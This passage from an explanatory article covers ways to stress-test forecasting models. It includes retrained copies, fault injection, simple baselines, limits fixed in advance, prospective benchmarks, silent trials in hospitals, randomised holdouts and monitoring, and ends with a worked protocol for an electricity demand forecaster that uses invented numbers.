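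Withholding places works the same way. Developers train the forecaster on every region but one, then test it on the region left out. External validation goes further. Someone, preferably not the developer, tests the finished forecaster at a site that contributed no data. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, lists a 2021 model with an AUROC of 0.86 at the original site and 0.75 elsewhere. The review attributes the drop to a different mix of patients, who may simply have been harder to predict. Running a simple model at the new site as well would help show whether they were. External validation requires agreements to share data, and one new site reveals only the differences present there.

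### Comparing retrained copies

Developers can reveal underspecification by training several copies of a model with different random seeds and comparing their forecasts on unusual inputs. They don't need to know the outcome, so the inputs can describe a day that has never happened, such as a public holiday at −20 °C.

Disagreement between copies sets a minimum on their error. If k copies make forecasts f₁ to f_k with an average of f̄, then for any outcome y

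(1/k)·Σ(fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/k)·Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The last term does not depend on y. If five copies predict 58, 61, 64, 67 and 70 gigawatts, it equals 18, so their root mean square error is at least 4.2 gigawatts whatever demand turns out to be.

Training ten copies of a forecaster takes ten times as much computation as training one. Agreement among the copies proves little, because they may all share a mistake. When D'Amour's team tested image networks on pixelated images, most of the drop in accuracy was common to every network they had trained. The test is stronger if it also includes models with different architectures and sets of inputs.

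### Injecting faults

A developer can take real faults from maintenance records, reproduce them in past inputs and increase their severity step by step. For a demand forecaster, the temperature reading might freeze for 1 hour, then 6, then 24. This shows how severe a fault must be before the model does worse than a simple fallback, which is when operators should switch to the fallback.

The test is easy to run, but models that ignore their inputs score well on it, as they do on *TS-Fault*. Pairing each fault with a real change corrects this. For example, the developer can lower demand by 5 gigawatts from some date onwards, in both the inputs and the outcomes, and check how quickly the forecaster adapts.

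### Simple baselines and results by condition

A complicated forecaster may predict no better than a simple one. In *Can machine learning support infection control measures by predicting carbapenemase-producing Enterobacterales colonization*, the best machine learning model for spotting patients who carry drug-resistant gut bacteria had an AUROC of 0.598, and logistic regression had 0.596. *TS-Arena* (2025), a platform for testing time-series foundation models on energy data, ranked two versions of one pretrained model, VisionTS++, below a rule that repeats the value from one season earlier.

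Running the baseline takes almost no effort, but the baseline has to be strong, and which one is strong depends on the series. For monthly retail sales, a strong baseline is the value from the same month a year earlier, while for air quality in Los Angeles it is the previous day's value.

Evaluators should repeat the same comparison for each place, condition and horizon. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) compared forecasts of the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity in nine Nordic zones. Averaged over the zones in 2025, a model built from many small decision trees had a percentage error of 7.3%, slightly better than the 7.6% of SARIMA, an older statistical method. In one Norwegian zone, however, the tree model's error was 10.2% and SARIMA's was 7.2%, so SARIMA would have been the better choice for scheduling electricity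 use there.

The forecast horizon also affects how models compare. On *TS-Arena*, the base version of Chronos-Bolt had about 13% less error than the large version of Moirai on quarter-hourly forecasts one day ahead, but the two performed equally well on hourly forecasts up to three days ahead.

Breaking results down by condition raises the risk of false alarms. A developer who checks 20 independent conditions at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one. Small groups also give noisy results, so developers should name the important conditions before anyone sees the scores.

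### Limits fixed in advance

Someone who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always find one that their preferred forecaster passes. Writing down the pass mark before running the test prevents this and requires only some planning.

Nicolaysen tested three foundation models against two older methods. Before running the models, he fixed and timestamped his analysis code and a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that his test would detect 80% of the time. With 361 forecast dates in 2025, the minimum detectable effect was 0.4 percentage points, and all three models beat both older methods by 0.95 to 1.35 points. Because the models' training data might have included data from 2025, he ran a second test on 14 dates from October 2026, just after the newest models came out. The minimum detectable effect for that test was 3.0 points.

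The foundation models again had lower errors, by 0.7 to 1.3 points, and four of the six comparisons had p-values below 0.05. Under his rule, he still had to report all six as "not determined". The rule was probably too strict, because he had estimated the noise from a comparison of the two older methods, which varied more than the differences he later measured. But his caution is reasonable, since the 14 four-day forecasts started on successive days, so they overlapped, and all came from a little over two weeks in one autumn. If limits fixed in advance turn out to be badly chosen, the remedy is to publish the reasoning and set better ones for the next test.

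### Forecasts recorded before the outcome

Prospective testing means recording forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, so the answers cannot leak to the forecaster, as they can in tests on past questions.

On *TS-Arena*, a model receives data up to the present and must submit its forecast before the next reading, which comes 15 minutes or an hour later. The platform keeps the original version of every reading, so later corrections can't alter the record of the data each model received. Its published results for 2025 were reconstructed rather than forecast live, though each foundation model was included only from its release date. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) is a similar benchmark that scores models only on data released after they join.

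*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known prospective test for language models, a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events whose answers are unknown when a model submits its forecast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, one system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

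One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their performance. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that nobody can collect human forecasts retroactively. The Metaculus platform avoids this problem by having humans and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points.

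Early prospective results can be unstable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary ranking in March 2026, but only one was in April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this point, but a ranking based on few outcomes can change quickly.

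Prospective tests also need simple baselines. On its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In the pseudonymous forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 entrants scored worse than that price and that none beat it after a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once. The leading AI system and the superforecasters both scored close to the price, so parity between them may mean only that each is about as good as copying it.

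The main drawback of prospective tests is how long they take. A winter that comes once in ten years has a 10% chance of falling in a one-year test and a 41% chance of falling in a five-year one. Prospective tests are therefore much better at catching leakage than at catching failures in rare conditions.

### Silent trials

In medicine, a prospective test is usually a silent trial. The model runs in the hospital on current patients, but clinicians do not see its output, so it cannot affect care.

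*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and had more problems on the right side. Giving the model age and side as inputs barely helped. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. Since they had found this fix by studying the trial's data, they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored 0.91. Testing on held-out original data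 could not have revealed the problem, because all of those images were JPEGs.

Some silent trials show a smaller drop. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) built a model at a Zurich hospital to predict which patients would miss a scan. Its AUROC fell from 0.65 on a random split to 0.61 in a 13-month silent trial. One of its most useful inputs was whether the reason for the appointment was missing, and missing reasons had become much rarer.

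A silent trial needs months, a working data feed and staff to collect the outcomes, and few developers run one. Only 2 of 37 studies in the review *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches* reported any live or prospective test. A review covered in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found that teams vary hugely in how they run silent trials and what they measure, so calling a test a silent trial does not guarantee that it is demanding. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a trial in which nobody sees the output cannot directly show whether the model saves anyone work or time.

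### Forecasts that change the outcome

Recorded traffic could not show how other drivers would react to a self-driving car's forecasts. Every passive test has this problem if people will act on the forecasts, because the forecasts did not influence the outcomes in the test data. In the theory of performative prediction, which Stanford MSE 125 introduces, the data distribution is written D(θ) because it depends on the deployed model, θ. Data from before deployment come from a different distribution, however large or clean the test set is. Silent trials have the same limitation because they prevent anyone from acting on the forecasts.

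A hypothetical sepsis model flags 1,000 patients and gives each a 30% risk. This estimate is correct, because 300 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. Clinicians treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the cases. The records then contain only 150 cases, so the model appears to have doubled the true risk. If the developers retrain it on those records, it will give similar patients a 15% risk, which may be too low for an alert. If so, clinicians will stop treating them early, and the rate will return to 30%.

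A randomised holdout avoids this problem by hiding the forecast, or withholding the action, in a random share of cases. If the hospital hides the alert for 100 of the 1,000 patients, about 30 of them will develop sepsis, compared with 135 (15%) of the other 900. The rate in the first group shows that the forecast was accurate, and the difference between the two rates shows that acting on it prevented half of the cases. Hiding the alerts would also lead to about 15 extra cases of sepsis among the 100, so a hospital could justify this only while it was unsure whether the alerts helped.

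McMahon and colleagues ran a milder version. After the silent trial, staff telephoned some of the patients at high risk of missing a scan and did not call others, who served as a control group. The share who missed their appointment was nearly the same in both groups, at 21.9% of everyone staff tried to call and 22.0% of the control group. Within the first group, 18.4% of patients who answered missed their appointment, compared with 26.7% of those whom staff could not reach. Taken alone, that difference would suggest that the calls worked, but people who answer the telephone were probably more likely to turn up anyway.

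With 274 and 460 patients in the two groups, the study could still have missed a benefit of about 6 percentage points. Assignment was only partly random, because all high-risk patients on days without calls went into the control group. Randomised holdouts can fail in other ways. A nurse who learns from the alerts may start to treat patients without alerts differently, and some forecasts, such as a published price forecast, reach everyone at once, so there is no one to hold out.

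Most electricity demand forecasts don't affect demand, because households never see them. An exception is when a forecast shortage leads the operator to ask the public to save power. If demand then falls 2 gigawatts short of the forecast, the appeal may have worked or the forecast may have been too high. The operator could find out which by leaving a random 5% of households out of the appeal and comparing their power use with that of the rest.

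### Monitoring, and when to withhold a forecast

Some weaknesses will get through every test, so developers also need to limit the damage after deployment. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models during that time. In the first six months, the AUROC of a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The system still ranked high-risk patients above low-risk ones, but its predicted risks became too extreme. Later the AUROC fell to 0.78 and the slope to 0.71.

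The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. Hospitals can count missing and late inputs immediately, whereas outcomes for one of the systems took up to eight weeks to arrive. The study is observational and covers a single organisation, so it does not prove that missing inputs caused the decline.

A grid operator learns actual demand quickly and can monitor forecast errors directly. In both settings, someone has to decide in advance what result will trigger action. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found that experts widely recommend monitoring, but that practical standards, including thresholds for action, are not yet fully specified.

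An operator can also withhold a forecast before any error occurs. The simplest rule compares each input with its range in the training data, and a better one also checks the combination of inputs, for example with the Mahalanobis distance that Xue used. When the inputs fall outside the limits, the system withholds its automatic forecast and staff switch to a fallback. Tighter limits let fewer bad forecasts through but make staff use the fallback more often. Input limits will not catch a change in how people respond to ordinary conditions, such as the fall in French electricity demand in the winter of 2022–23, because it shows up only in the forecast errors.

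### A full protocol for an electricity demand forecaster

All the numbers in this example are invented. A grid operator has hourly records from 2012 to 2025 and wants a forecaster that runs at noon and predicts every hour of the next day, up to 36 hours ahead. Demand averages 50 gigawatts, and the operator keeps 3 gigawatts in reserve. It has three candidates:

- Model A is a large neural network that uses recent demand, the calendar and the temperature forecast.
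- Model B has a fixed relation between cold and heating demand, plus a small network that corrects it using recent demand.
- Model C is a regression on temperature and the calendar alone.

The team proceeds as follows.

1. It sets aside 2024 and 2025 as the test set. Using archived temperature forecasts, it identifies six severe cold spells between 2012 and 2023 and removes them from the training data, with a week on either side. Four are for comparing the models, and the other two stay locked away.
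2. It writes down the rules. A candidate fails if its mean absolute error in any stress test exceeds 2.5 gigawatts or the error of a forecast that repeats the same hour last week. It also fails if ten retrained copies differ by a standard deviation of more than 1.5 gigawatts on a holiday at −20 °C. The candidate with the lowest validation error among those that pass wins.
3. It measures validation error by rolling-origin evaluation, refitting each model every month from 2019 to 2023 and dropping the last 35 hours of training pairs each time. The inputs are archived temperature forecasts, not recorded temperatures.
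4. It tests the models on the four cold spells, on a temperature input that freezes for 24 hours, and on a lasting drop of 5 gigawatts in demand, starting a week after the drop.

| Invented results, in gigawatts | A | B | C | Same hour last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation error, without the cold spells | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| Error in the withheld cold spells | 5.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
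| Error with frozen temperature input | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Error after a lasting drop in demand | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation between ten copies | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Model A has the lowest validation error but fails on the cold spells and on the comparison of copies. Its average error in severe cold is larger than the whole reserve. Model C handles the cold spells but cannot adapt to a lasting change because it does not use recent demand. Model B is the remaining option, although its validation error is 7.5% higher than A's.

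Four cold spells are a small sample, so the team checks that the result does not rest on one of them. A's error exceeds B's in all four, by 2.4, 3.7, 3.0 and 2.9 gigawatts. If each spell counts as one case, the mean difference is 3.0 gigawatts, with a 95% interval of about 2.1 to 3.9.

The team then runs B once on the locked data. B's error is 0.89 gigawatts in 2024–2025 and 2.3 gigawatts in the two remaining cold spells, within the limits of 1.0 and 2.5 that the team had written down for this test. If B had failed, the team would have needed new data for another final test.

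From November to March, the team runs B alongside the existing forecaster without acting on B's forecasts. In the first two weeks, B's error is 1.4 gigawatts. The team discovers that the new temperature forecast reaches the system at 12:30 p.m., so B has been using the previous day's. Moving the run to 1 p.m. reduces the error to 0.9 gigawatts.

The operator refits B on all the data, including the cold spells, and deploys it with a rule for withholding its forecasts. If the temperature forecast is more than 2 °C below the coldest training day, more than three hourly readings are missing, or B's average error over any week exceeds 1.5 gigawatts, a duty forecaster starts from model C's figure and raises the reserve.

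### Objections to stress testing

Developers can overfit stress tests as they overfit validation sets. Stanford MSE 125 describes how Volkswagen's engine software detected the official emissions test and turned on full emissions controls only during the test. A forecasting team can unintentionally do something similar by adjusting its model until it does well on the same four cold spells. If the team tries 100 equally good, independent versions, the best-scoring one will look better than it is by about 1.25 standard deviations of the error in a single spell. The protocol therefore keeps two spells out of development, though two cases are a weak check.

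Nobody can list every possible shift. A team writing tests in 2019 would probably not have included a pandemic that emptied offices and schools. But it could have included a large, lasting change in demand without specifying a cause, and a model that adapts to such a change has some protection against causes nobody thought of. Passing the tests shows only that the forecaster performed adequately under the conditions tested.

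A model's error can also rise on a hard test because the conditions are harder to predict, even if the model isn't fragile. In the example, the simple baseline's error rises from 2.4 to 6.0 gigawatts in the cold spells, so part of the rise in every model's error may be unavoidable. The comparison between A and B avoids this problem because both are tested on the same days with the same temperature forecasts. If every candidate had exceeded the fixed limit of 2.5 gigawatts, however, the reason might have been that forecasting is harder in severe cold.

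Average error is still the right measure for many routine uses, such as trading with losses proportional to the error. If severe cold occurs on two days a year, model A's average error would be 0.82 gigawatts and B's 0.87, so a trader should choose A. B would have the lower average only if there were more than about seven such days a year. The grid operator should still choose B because it has to prevent blackouts.
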